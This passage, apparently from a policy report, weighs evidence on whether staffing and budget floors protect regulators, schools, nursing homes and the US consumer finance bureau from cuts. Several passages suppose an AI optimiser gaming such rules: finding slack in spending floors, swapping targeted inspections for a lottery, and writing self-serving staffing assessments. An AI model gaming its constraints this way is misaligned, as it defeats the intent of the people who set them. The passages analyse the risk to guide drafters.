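However, both the agency and its opponents can manipulate the number. An agency that wants more staff can work slowly, while a government that wants fewer can reduce the delay by pressing officials to reject complaints after a quick glance. If software drafted the decisions and each official signed 160 a year, the formula would imply that the regulator needed only 32 officials, and 18 people would appear surplus because AI had replaced their work. FRA recommends independent reviews of workload, which could at least check whether officials still read the complaints.

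Counts of finished work have similar limits. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that European privacy regulators began 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 the year before. It also reports 1,299 procedures in which one regulator takes the lead on behalf of the others, up from 982, and 572 of them led to final decisions. These figures suggest that the regulators are getting a good deal of work done, but they don't show whether capacity has caught up with demand, because they leave out how many officials did the work and how long people waited.

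Audit offices provide a rare measure of quality because assessors use a common framework to compare their manuals and actual audits with international standards. IDI reports that 70 percent of the offices assessed had financial-audit manuals that met the benchmark, but only 25 percent carried out financial audits that did. For audits of whether officials followed the rules, the shares were 52 and 16 percent. An office has no obvious reason to want a bad result, so these figures avoid most of the bias in reported need. More money might not close the gap between manuals and practice, since an office can have enough auditors and still not train them to follow its manual.

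### Which guarantees go with delivery

The best evidence supports combining several guarantees. Melton and Ginsburg found that rules on choosing judges and rules on removing them reinforced each other, while other protections made no measurable difference. Their study concerns judicial independence, but extending it to budgets is a reasonable inference, because a director whom the finance minister can dismiss is unlikely to insist on money the law guarantees.

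Some evidence supports keeping an institution's budget out of the government's hands. Audit offices that had enough money scored 0.74 out of 1 on IDI's measure of financial and administrative autonomy, compared with 0.49 for the rest. But the same people answered both the funding and autonomy questions, and rich countries' offices tend to have more autonomy, so wealth may explain part of the difference. Only 20 percent of offices send their budget straight to the legislature, while 74 percent must first send it to the finance ministry, which decides the amount. Some privacy regulators are in a worse position, because the ministry that approves their budget also runs databases that they supervise.

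There is little comparative evidence on the right to sue. In 43 percent of countries the audit office can appeal to a supreme court or similar body against government interference, but IDI does not report whether those offices have more money. The privacy regulators' experience suggests that it matters who holds the right. People can sue a regulator that neglects their complaint, which directs its resources towards complaints and uses some of them to defend the lawsuits, but does not give it more.

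None of these studies compares agencies with a numerical floor to agencies promised "necessary" resources, so the argument for a number is still that a court can easily enforce it. But a floor set at the privacy regulators' 2016 staffing would have permitted every shortage they now report.

Written law is also only part of what protects these institutions. When the OECD asked 50 audit offices what strengthened their independence, 58 percent of the factors they named were informal, such as reputation and political custom, and 42 percent were legal. These answers are opinions, but they fit the finding that the same central bank law is associated with different results in different countries. They also suggest that a guarantee that restrains a government could fail to restrain an optimiser. A finance minister may fund the auditors partly because colleagues and newspapers would object to cutting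 their budget. Such objections would not restrain an optimiser constrained only by the wording of its rules, so drafters should expect it to treat a guarantee as the least restrained governments do.

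## Experiments and natural experiments: what happens when inputs are raised or fixed

A lottery can separate the effect of a guarantee from the effect of the kind of government that adopts one, which comparisons between countries cannot fully do. If researchers randomly choose half of 300 schools to receive extra money, the two halves should otherwise be alike on average, so a later gap in test scores that is too large to be chance probably comes from the money.

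When no one will assign a change by lottery, researchers look for a natural experiment, such as a rule change that affects some institutions but not others. Suppose one state sets a minimum staffing level for nursing homes, and care rises from 3.0 to 3.3 hours per resident per day. In a neighbouring state without a minimum, it rises from 3.0 to 3.15 hours over the same years. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two increases, 0.15 hours, or 5 percent of the original level.

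That estimate is right only if both states would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is often doubtful. ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department, studied eight states with minimum staffing rules for nursing homes and found that recent changes to the rules typically followed publicity about poor care. After such publicity, homes might hire more staff even if the rules stayed the same.

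Most of the experiments also test an increase in an input, while a capacity constraint prevents a decrease. The effects can be very different, since a tenth lawyer may add little to an office that would collapse without its first five. A finding that extra money achieves nothing therefore shows that money was not what held the institution back, but not that the institution could manage on less.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

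The experiment closest to the invented food-safety inspectorate took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator had too few staff to visit factories as often as the rules required. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspection at half of 960 plants, chosen at random whether or not inspectors suspected them.

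Compliance rose only slightly. The four economists explain why in Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*. Plants that would have been just over the legal limit cleaned up enough to fall just under it, but other plants did not cut pollution much. The regulator punished only extreme polluters, sometimes by shutting them down, and it was already visiting most of them often. The extra inspections found many more plants at one or two times the limit, which the regulator did not punish, but no more at five or ten times.

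When the regulator chose its own targets, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices, using the experiment to estimate the model's parameters. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. At that ratio, an optimiser that kept every inspector at work but replaced their choice of plants with a lottery would lose two thirds of the benefit, while still meeting any floor on staff or inspections. The effect is the same as lowering quality, although in Gujarat the researchers imposed the lottery for the experiment and nobody was trying to game anything.

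The factor of three comes from a simulation and depends on how well the model describes the regulator. It is still relevant to the earlier suggestion that files be assigned to inspectors by lottery. A drafter can use a lottery to choose the inspector, but the choice of plant is better left to people who know the factories. This discretion allows a corrupt inspector to spare a friend, but in Gujarat the inspectors' knowledge evidently outweighed that risk.

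The experiment doesn't show that the discretion has to be human. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information, because it judged a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. An AI system with better data might well choose targets better than the inspectors did. The result is a reason to protect good targeting, and protecting inspectors is one way to do that only as long as they are the ones who target well.

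The regulator required the factories to install pollution-control equipment, but this did little to control pollution. Nearly all of them installed it, and pollution fell sharply when a plant ran it. But many plants left the equipment idle, and even doubling inspections got few of them to switch it on.

An earlier experiment in Gujarat tested the quality of information. Many plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Because the plant chose and paid the auditor, the reported readings tended to fall just below the limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the same four economists report changing this arrangement for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to report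 falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The comparison plants also had auditors, so the difference lay in the auditors' incentives, which a minimum number of auditors would not have changed.

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, studied 317 plants in the Gujarati city of Surat, all with devices that measured their emissions continuously. A randomly chosen group also had to hold a permit for each unit they emitted, and faced a predictable charge if they held too few. These plants emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others. Information and penalties were complements here, as inspectors and lawyers are in the food-safety inspectorate, because the emissions data did much more good when a penalty reliably followed.

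### School grants in Tanzania

Schools have been the main setting for experiments with budgets and staff, because a country has thousands of them and their pupils can all sit the same test. For *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (2019), Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues divided 350 Tanzanian primary schools into four groups by lottery.

| What the school received | Number of schools | Effect on test scores after two years |
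|---|---|---|
| A grant of about $6 per pupil a year | 70 | None detected |
| A bonus for teachers of about $3 for each test a pupil passed | 70 | Small and uncertain |
| Both | 70 | About 0.2 standard deviations higher |
| Neither | 140 | (comparison group) |

A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a pupil from exactly the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile.

The grants reached the schools, which spent them on things like textbooks. Schools and parents cut some of their own spending in response, but total spending still rose. The extra spending made no difference to learning unless a bonus gave teachers a reason to use what the money bought. Together, the grant and the bonus raised learning by significantly more than the sum of their separate effects, which is the usual test for whether two inputs are complements.

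Teachers in these schools were not making good use of textbooks to begin with, so a guaranteed minimum textbook budget would have protected spending that had no effect. The guarantee would have been worthwhile only in a school where teachers were already using the books well.

The bonus complicates the argument against output control, because it paid teachers by results and learning improved when it was combined with the grant. The researchers measured learning with separate tests that carried no bonus, so teachers had not simply drilled the answers to the paid ones. But both sets of tests covered the same basic subjects. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about the parts of a job that no test covers. Early reading and arithmetic are about as easy to test as any result of a public service, and an inspectorate produces nothing comparable.

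### Double pay for Indonesian teachers

In 2005 Indonesia passed a law that promised certified teachers an allowance equal to their basic salary. The government could not afford to pay everyone at once, so teachers had to queue for certification. De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues (2018), in *Double for Nothing?*, arranged for eligible teachers at 120 randomly chosen schools to skip the queue, and compared them with teachers at 240 other schools.

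Two and three years later, the teachers who had skipped the queue were more satisfied with their income, reported less financial stress and were less likely to have a second job. Their pupils had learned no more than other pupils, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a modest improvement.

Certification was the part of this bargain meant to ensure quality. Early plans included a demanding test of teachers' competence, but after teachers objected, the government let most of them qualify by submitting a portfolio of documents. The state therefore paid for a higher standard but mostly received documents in return. Teachers' opposition had helped weaken the standard before it took effect, which lowered quality without any dismissals.

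The experiment covered only teachers who already had the job. Doubling pay might attract more capable people to teaching over twenty years, but a three-year study could not detect that. The results also have little bearing on the US Constitution's guarantee of judges' pay, which Hamilton defended as a protection against pressure from the legislature, not as a way to make judges work harder.

A natural experiment in Ghana counts against the common argument that better pay makes officials more honest. The government doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2015), in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, used records from more than 2,100 truck journeys to compare Ghana's police with officers in neighbouring countries, whose pay had not changed, and with other Ghanaian officials along the same roads. The better-paid police put more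 effort into collecting bribes and took more money from drivers in total. One reform on one set of highways cannot settle the question, but it suggests that more money without supervision can make an institution worse at its job.

### Minimum staffing in American nursing homes

Several American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of hours of care per resident per day, which is almost exactly how a drafter would write a capacity constraint. Chen and Grabowski (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied what happened when California and Ohio tightened their rules.

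Total nursing hours rose by 5 percent on average. But the rules counted an hour from a nurse's aide the same as an hour from a professional nurse, and homes responded by employing fewer professional nurses relative to aides. The rules also ignored staff who do not look after residents directly, such as cleaners and kitchen workers, and homes cut their numbers. Managers who were only trying to contain costs therefore both lowered the quality of nursing hours and cut the staff whose work complements nursing.

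A hypothetical home with 100 residents shows how strong the temptation is to replace nurses with aides. The home provides 300 hours of care a day. Nurses work 90 of those hours at $40 an hour, and aides work 210 at $18. A new staffing minimum requires 315 hours. The cheapest way to comply without cutting nurse hours is to add 15 aide hours, which costs 15 × $18 = $270 a day. If the home also replaces 10 nurse hours with 10 aide hours, it saves 10 × ($40 − $18) = $220, so complying costs only $50 a day. The home still meets the rule in full, but the nurses' share of the hours falls from 30 percent to about 25 percent (80 ÷ 315).

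Residents still seem to have gained. Chen and Grabowski found that inspectors cited homes for fewer severe failings, and that some health conditions that need intensive nursing improved. A constraint can be better than none even when the regulated party games it. The extra hours apparently helped residents more than the loss of skill and cleaners hurt them, at least on the outcomes that inspectors and medical records capture.

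California and Ohio already had weaker rules, so the 5 percent measures the effect of raising a minimum rather than having one. Bowblis and Ghattas therefore studied New Mexico and Vermont, which had no minimum staffing level for homes before the early 2000s.

In a larger study published in March 2026, Rachel Werner and three co-authors followed nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023, including 11 states that had no minimum at any point. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute that Werner directs, minimums raised staffing without causing the closures the industry had long predicted. Most of the new staff were aides and licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses. That fits the earlier finding about skill, although adding aides is less harmful than replacing nurses with them.

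In the homes' accounts, labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year, but net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000, which Werner calls a bit of a mystery. Homes may have taken more patients whose insurance pays well, or states may have raised what they pay per resident. She also mentions transactions with related companies. If a home's owner also owns its building, the home can pay inflated rent and appear to have no money left for nurses, until a staffing rule forces the owner to find some. A spending floor would be easy to evade in the same way, because the inflated rent would count towards it.

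### Floors that homes ignored, and one that Congress stopped

Managers can simply ignore a staffing rule if nobody enforces it. Medical Xpress (2024) reported from payroll and regulatory records that over two thirds of New York's nursing homes and over half of Massachusetts's were staffed below the legal minimum in the last quarter of 2023. This noncompliance was more extensive than any of the subtler gaming in these studies, but it was visible because homes must send their payroll records to the federal government.

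Some of those homes may have been unable to recruit enough staff. Penn LDI cites figures from the advocacy group PHI that the number of certified nursing assistants fell by 20 percent in ten years, to about 492,000 in 2024, with a median income of $30,586 a year. Annual turnover is close to 100 percent. A home could therefore meet its staffing minimum every day and still have almost no one on the ward who knew the residents a year earlier.

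The federal government tried to close the gap over skill. Its rule of 2024 required 3.48 hours of care per resident per day, divided as follows, according to Altarum's *Nursing Home Staffing Shortages and the New Federal Nursing Home Standards* (2024):

2.45 (aides) + 0.55 (registered nurses) + 0.48 (further nursing hours) = 3.48 hours.

A home could not have met the federal rule's minimum for registered nurses by hiring more aides. California's current rule is weaker in this respect. It requires three and a half hours in total, including two hours and 24 minutes from nursing assistants, but does not reserve the rest for registered nurses. The federal rule set no minimum for cleaners or cooks, so homes could still have cut those staff.

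The federal rule never took effect. Industry groups sued as soon as the government issued it, Congress postponed it by ten years in 2025, and the Trump administration then repealed it. State rules are again the only numerical minimums. Werner's team had projected that the federal rule would save about 13,000 lives a year, but nobody can now check that figure against experience. The episode reminds drafters that the people a minimum restrains may find it easier to have it removed than to get around it.

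### Ratios for hospital nurses

California uses a different kind of rule for its hospitals, one that ties staffing to workload. Since 2004 the state has limited how many patients one nurse may look after, and since 2005 the limit on a general ward has been five. Such a ward needs six nurses for 30 patients and 12 for 60, so a hospital must add nurses as its patient numbers grow. The European privacy regulators had no such rule, and the complaints they received grew faster than their staff.

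*Contradicting Fears, California's Nurse-to-Patient Mandate Did Not Reduce the Skill Level of the Nursing Workforce in Hospitals* (McHugh, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) found that patients received roughly half an hour more nursing a day than the researchers would have expected without the law, and that the nurses' average level of training did not fall. Many people had expected hospitals to comply cheaply by using licensed vocational nurses, who have less training and earn less, because the rule allowed them to make up as many as half of the required nurses. One likely reason for the contrast with nursing homes is that only licensed nurses counted, so a hospital could not fill the quota with aides. Hospitals also treat sicker people and have more to lose from a mistake.

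The effect on patients is less clear. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes*, compared hospitals that already met the ratios with hospitals that had to hire. The second group did hire, but its measured patient safety did not improve relative to the first. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *The Lancet*, found a more favourable result in Queensland, Australia. They compared 27 public hospitals that came under a ratio with 28 that did not, and estimated that the extra nurses prevented 145 deaths.

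Both results may be right, because hospitals differ in how many nurses they start with, and a rule will help most where there were dangerously few. The Californian result does not justify going back to the old staffing, since it compares a reasonable number of nurses with a slightly larger one. It does mean that a minimum set well above what an institution needs can cost a lot while adding very little protection.

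### Federal grants and local cuts

A budget floor raises total funding only if other funders don't cut their contributions by the same amount in response. Title I is an American programme that gives federal money to schools with many poor children. In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004), the economist Nora Gordon used a quirk in the Title I formula. A district's grant depended on the number of poor children at the last census, and the government updated that number only once a decade. When the 1990 figures replaced those from 1980, some districts' grants jumped from one year to the next, although poverty there had been changing gradually for ten years.

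In Gordon's data, each additional federal dollar at first raised spending on schools by about a dollar. Over the next three years, local governments reduced their own contributions, relative to what they would otherwise have spent, until they had offset nearly all the increase. Economists call this crowding-out. It requires only that the optimiser withdraw unprotected money that does the same job as the protected money, so it can happen without dilution, lower quality, idle staff or a shortage of complementary inputs.

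The loss is not always so large. Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013), in *Local Responses to Federal Grants*, studied the introduction of Title I in the American South in the 1960s. Each Title I dollar raised school spending by 46 cents in the average district, because local governments offset the other 54 cents. In districts that raised so little in local taxes that they had hardly anything to cut, spending rose by nearly the full dollar. Crowding-out therefore seems to have depended more on whether districts could cut their own funding than on their intentions.

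Congress had foreseen the problem. Title I includes a maintenance-of-effort rule, which generally requires a district to keep its state and local spending at 90 percent or more of the previous year's level. Gordon's districts could still offset nearly the whole grant without breaking this rule. A district that spends $5,000 per pupil and receives an extra $100 from Washington could cut its own spending by $500, five times the amount needed to cancel the grant. It might not have to cut its budget at all. If costs rise by 3 percent and the district raises its budget by 1 percent, its own spending falls by about $100 per pupil in real terms within a year, and its budget stays well above the 90 percent limit.

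The federal welfare programme for poor families has a similar rule that looks stricter. Since 1996, states have had to keep spending at least 80 percent of what they spent on the programme's predecessors in 1994, or 75 percent if enough recipients are working. *State Maintenance of Effort Requirements and Trends* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that states met this requirement and that many reported spending far more. They did so partly because a state that exceeded its minimum could qualify for an easier target on how many recipients must work. States therefore looked for more spending to count, including spending on existing programmes and, in some cases, spending by charities, so reported spending could rise without any family receiving more help.

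The required sum also stays at its 1994 dollar amount, and prices rose by about 55 percent between then and 2012. A state that spent exactly the minimum in both years would have bought about a third less in 2012. Inflation and a generous definition of what counts toward the minimum both weakened the rule.

Parents adjust their own spending in response to grants, as local governments do. Das, Dercon and colleagues (2013), in *School Inputs, Household Substitution, and Test Scores*, studied grants to schools in India and Zambia. Pupils' scores improved when a grant was unexpected. When families expected it, they spent less on books and materials themselves, and scores did not change. People can anticipate guaranteed funding, so the benefits of a one-off grant are a poor guide to the effects of a permanent floor.

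Sustained increases in funding can have large effects. From the 1970s, courts in many American states ruled school funding systems unconstitutional and ordered changes. Jackson, Johnson and Persico (2016), in *The Effects of School Spending on Educational and Economic Outcomes*, compared children who were at school before and after these reforms. They estimated that spending 10 percent more in each of a child's 12 school years raised adult wages by about 7 percent, with the largest gains among children from poor families.

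This is evidence that budgets can matter, despite the results from Tanzania and Indonesia. The American reforms lasted for a whole childhood, and districts used the money for smaller classes and longer school years as well as higher pay. The reforms also took place in a rich country where most teachers came to work. Because the money followed from court rulings, the states had less freedom to take it back than the districts in Gordon's study had. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed for the same children at the same time, which is harder to defend over 12 years than over two.

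### From nursing homes to courts

Almost everyone involved in schools and nursing homes wants the service to exist. An owner who replaces nurses with aides wants to save money, not to make residents ill. Courts and regulators, however, restrain people, some of whom want to avoid restraint and may control the budget. Such a person would go beyond meeting a staffing floor as cheaply as possible, and might pay extra for inspectors who never report violations. The residents' gains in California and Ohio are therefore weaker evidence that a floor would protect a court, because they depended on managers who were at worst indifferent to residents' care. Gujarat's regulator and Ghana's police are closer to the institutions a drafter worries about, and neither did much more good when it received more of a single input.

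The parties that gamed these rules were also not very good at it. Local governments took three years to absorb their Title I increases, presumably because budgets and tax rates change slowly and nobody was looking for ways to exploit the grant. An AI optimiser told to cut costs could read the 90 percent rule and find the slack in it when drafting its first budget. It could also combine methods that the nursing homes and school districts used separately, such as filling posts with novices and cutting support staff while letting inflation shrink the budget. A capable optimiser with the same incentive, facing the same wording, would probably cause larger losses than these studies found.

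Researchers also use institutions' own records to measure gaming. Chen and Grabowski could see the shift from nurses to aides because homes reported the two separately. If the reports had given only total hours, the same change would have looked like a 5 percent improvement.

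## Case reports: cuts to United States agencies in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US government set out to shrink several of its own agencies within weeks, and its leaders openly wanted to abolish some of them. The lawsuits that followed documented in detail which inputs the agencies lost first and which legal protections held.

Case reports like these are good evidence of how a method works and in what order things happened. They can't show how often governments use such methods, because agencies that accept a cut quietly rarely end up in court. They also can't establish what an agency would have achieved without the cut.

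### Weakening an agency without changing its statute

The law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs described the pattern four years earlier, in *Structural Deregulation*. Ordinary deregulation repeals or weakens a particular rule. It usually has to follow a public procedure, a court can review it, and the next government can reverse it fairly easily. In structural deregulation, a president leaves the rules and the statute alone but weakens the agency's ability to carry them out. Presidents Nixon and Reagan both did some of this by withholding money and deliberately understaffing agencies.

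In a sequel, Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, matched their list of tactics to the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term:

| What the president weakens | Tactics | Example from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Leave posts empty, dismiss people or press them to resign | About two million civil servants received an offer to resign and stay on the payroll until September; a reported 65,000 accepted |
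| Leadership | Leave agencies without permanent heads, or remove board members | Dismissals left two labour and employment agencies without the quorum they need for most formal work |
| Resources | Freeze or redirect money, or fill staff time with busywork | The White House froze most foreign aid, and for a time most domestic grants and loans |
| Expertise | Sideline specialists or move them elsewhere | Environmental lawyers at the Justice Department had to move to immigration work |
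| Reputation | Disparage the agency and its staff | Elon Musk, whom the president had put in charge of cost-cutting, called the foreign aid agency "evil" |

Jurisdiction is missing from the list because Freeman and Jacobs treat a legal interpretation that shrinks an agency's authority as ordinary deregulation, which opponents can challenge in court.

They found few legal limits on the other tactics. The Constitution obliges a president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but judges may be unable to enforce that duty. The statute that governs how agencies make decisions generally doesn't cover the president, and it exempts agency management and personnel from its rule-making procedures. Other laws protect civil servants, regulate how presidents fill vacancies and forbid them to withhold money that Congress has granted, but presidents can work around all three. Freeman and Jacobs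 therefore looked mainly to Congress, which could write safeguards into statutes in advance or investigate afterwards. They admitted that all such reforms had serious drawbacks and would be hard to pass. In 2025 they wrote that they had not been pessimistic enough about presidents but had perhaps been too pessimistic about courts, since several judges had already blocked parts of the campaign.

Some of the cuts damaged work that nobody had set out to stop. The Food and Drug Administration dismissed staff and within months planned to rehire for several kinds of job, including travel bookers, according to Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes*. Food plant inspectors travel constantly and depend on people to book their trips. The cost-cutter at the invented food inspectorate deliberately cut the legal budget that its inspectors relied on, whereas the FDA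 apparently cut its inspectors' support by mistake. At the Department of Education, which lost nearly half its workforce, staffing at the statistics institute fell by 90 percent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration's Mass Layoffs of Federal Workers Are Illegal*. The institute produces the data used for Title I grants, so cutting its staff could impair the grants even though the cut did not mention them.

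### How the consumer bureau lost its money

The best-documented case is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 crash to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer financial products. Trump and other senior officials wanted to abolish it, but only Congress could do that, and it did not.

Congress votes on most federal agencies' budgets every year. The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for the amount the director thinks the bureau needs, up to a legal cap. Congressional committees cannot review the request. This protects the bureau from a hostile Congress, but a hostile director can ask for nothing. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting director on 7 February 2025. The next day he decided that the roughly $700 million it already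 held was "sufficient" for the coming quarter, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025).

In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. That cut the most the bureau could request by 46 percent. In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interpreted the funding statute in a way that would have reduced that maximum to zero. The statute lets the Federal Reserve pay the bureau out of its "combined earnings". The office concluded that "earnings" meant profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses since 2022.

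Amy Berman Jackson, the district judge overseeing the main lawsuit, rejected the new interpretation on 30 December 2025, and Vought asked the Federal Reserve for money in January. The guarantee survived only because somebody was already in court and could bring the question to a judge before the money ran out.

### Stopping the work

The bureau's leaders stopped its work before they tried to dismiss most of its staff. On 3 February 2025 Vought's predecessor told employees to pause most activities unless the law required them or he had approved them. Vought repeated the instruction on 8 February. Two days later he told staff to "not perform any work tasks" without permission from the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta. The two sides dispute whether this third message still exempted work that the law required. Paoletta approved some legally required tasks that same day, but it was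 2 March before he told all staff that such work needed no permission. In the meantime, staff neglected some legally required work, including maintaining the public database of consumer complaints.

For those three weeks, the bureau was much like the inspectorate whose experts stay on full pay and do nothing. It still had nearly all its staff, money and powers. Neglecting the complaints database also weakened a second input, information, because the database is one of the bureau's main sources on what banks and lenders are doing. This happened even though the bureau's right to collect data had not changed.

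Managers then decided to cancel every contract in five of the bureau's divisions and all but two in a sixth, though they later reversed some of these decisions. They moved to give up the headquarters lease and planned to remove the software that let people work from home. They dismissed 215 employees on probation or fixed terms, including the student loan ombudsman, a post required by law. After these dismissals, the leaders planned two rounds of layoffs covering at least 80 percent of the remaining workforce.

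Most of this account comes from the judges in the appeals court's majority, who ruled for the government. They had no reason to exaggerate the disruption, so their statement that required work went undone is stronger evidence than the same claim from the staff union would be.

The bureau kept its jurisdiction and its enforcement powers. It continued to administer the 18 older consumer laws that Congress had transferred to it, and it could still investigate companies and take them to court. In June 2026, *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity aimed at undoing its earlier work. That undoing is hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of policy, because a new government may lawfully drop its predecessor's cases.

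### A judge's list of protected inputs

The staff union and several consumer groups sued in February 2025. On 28 March Judge Jackson found that the government had "no intention of operating the CFPB at all" and issued an injunction, a court order that would bind the bureau's leaders until she could decide the case. She wanted to make sure that the bureau "hasn't been choked out of its very existence" by then, Law & Crime reported. Under her order the leaders had to

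- reinstate the employees they had dismissed since 10 February, and dismiss nobody else except for individual cause;
- order no further stoppage of work;
- rescind the contract cancellations;
- give staff either an equipped office or the means to work remotely;
- maintain the complaints telephone line, website and database;
- destroy no records.

This is a real capacity constraint, and it combines several inputs, as the theory recommends. It also partly addresses non-use by forbidding leaders to order people to stand down, but it doesn't require anyone to open an investigation. Nor did its terms cover the bureau's funding, which came into dispute that November.

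The appeals court soon tested, without intending to, how a fixed rule differs from a promise of whatever is "necessary". On 11 April it relaxed the injunction to let the bureau lay off anyone whom it found, after a "particularized assessment", to be unnecessary for its statutory duties. Within days the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 80 percent of its workforce and told the court that it had made the assessments. On 28 April the judges withdrew permission for layoffs altogether rather than examine whether the bureau had made them. They later explained that they had preferred this to trying "to police compliance".

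The looser standard had lasted 17 days. The party that wanted the cuts also made the assessment, held the evidence and could act before anyone checked the assessment. An AI optimiser told to keep only necessary staff would be in the same position, and it could write a plausible assessment of every employee in an afternoon. One episode does not prove that such standards always fail, and a less determined management might have applied this one honestly.

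### Who was allowed to sue

On 15 August 2025 an appeals panel struck down the injunction by two votes to one. The majority held that employees who lose their jobs must take their claims to specialised boards, and that the other plaintiffs had not identified a specific, final decision that a court could review. In the majority's view, the plaintiffs had inferred the alleged decision to shut the bureau from many smaller ones. The majority did not decide whether a president may close an agency that Congress created. Freeman and Jacobs had warned in 2021 that a president who acts through many small steps may never take one that the law lets people challenge.

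The specialised boards were not a dependable alternative, because they could lose their own capacity to hear appeals. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, lacked a quorum for part of 2025. Lawfare reported that another appeals court sent one group of employees back to an ordinary judge for that reason. In 2026 the government's personnel office proposed to take over layoff appeals itself. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *OPM Reduction-in-Force Plan Would Fail at High Court* (2026), argues that this plan breaches the separation of powers. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that several people confirmed to oversight and workforce posts in August 2026 were to lead agencies that the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened.

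Plaintiffs from outside the bureau had more success in establishing their right to sue. The panel accepted that consumer groups and one widower had suffered a real injury. The widower's late wife had been unable to meet the student-loan ombudsman because the bureau had dismissed that official. These plaintiffs still lost because there was no final decision for them to challenge.

The panel's ruling never took practical effect. In December 2025 the full appeals court threw it out and agreed to hear the case again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB* explains that the April 2025 ban on layoffs stayed in force in the meantime.

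### A third of the staff gone without a layoff

In late March 2026 the government submitted a more moderate plan. It would keep about 556 employees, with some in every main function, including supervision and enforcement. The bureau argued that this was enough to meet its legal duties. It had once employed about 1,723 people and by then had about 1,174, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026). News reports therefore described the same plan in two ways:

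(1,723 − 556) ÷ 1,723 = 68 percent of the original staff

(1,174 − 556) ÷ 1,174 = 53 percent of the remaining staff

Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reported a cut of about two thirds, and Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reported a cut of about half. A rule that limited reductions to a share of current staff would get weaker each time people left, because the share would be measured against a smaller workforce. A drafter should tie the limit to the number of staff on a fixed date.

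The bureau's staff fell from 1,723 to 1,174, a loss of 549 people, or 32 percent, although the courts had blocked the mass layoffs throughout. Some of those people would have left anyway, and the figures don't separate resignations from retirements. But the injunction forbade dismissal and did not require the bureau to replace anyone who left, so its leaders could wait for staff to leave. They could also make staying less attractive. In May 2026 the bureau said it would reassign all its staff to headquarters in Washington, which Reuters thought likely to drive resignations. An examiner with a family in San Francisco might well resign rather than move.

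The bureau's experience weakens the case for the earlier advice to forbid actions that reduce staff instead of requiring a fixed number. That advice was meant to stop an optimiser from blocking retirements, but a rule of that kind at the bureau allowed departures to achieve much of the reduction a layoff would have. A duty to advertise every vacancy within, say, sixty days would help without stopping anyone from leaving. A ban on moving people's workplaces would also help, though managers sometimes have honest reasons to close an office.

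On 19 June 2026 the full appeals court refused to let the layoffs begin immediately. It sent the new plan back to Judge Jackson to decide whether changed circumstances justified altering her injunction. It declined to give her the 45-day deadline the government wanted. She would have had to rule on whether 556 people could do the work Congress had assigned to the bureau.

She never had to, because on 10 July she approved an agreement between the bureau and the union to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, in June. At his hearing Johnson said he had an "open mind" on how many workers the bureau needed (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

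Vought's term as acting director ended on 1 August, and Paoletta, who had been in charge of approving work during the stoppage, took over (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). A Senate committee voted along party lines on 17 September to send Johnson's nomination to the full Senate (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, was still urging senators to confirm him in early December (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026), so the freeze was presumably still in force.

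The agreement protects the agency's staff only while the agency lacks a permanent leader, even though Freeman and Jacobs count that lack among the things that weaken an agency.

### "The minimum presence and function required"

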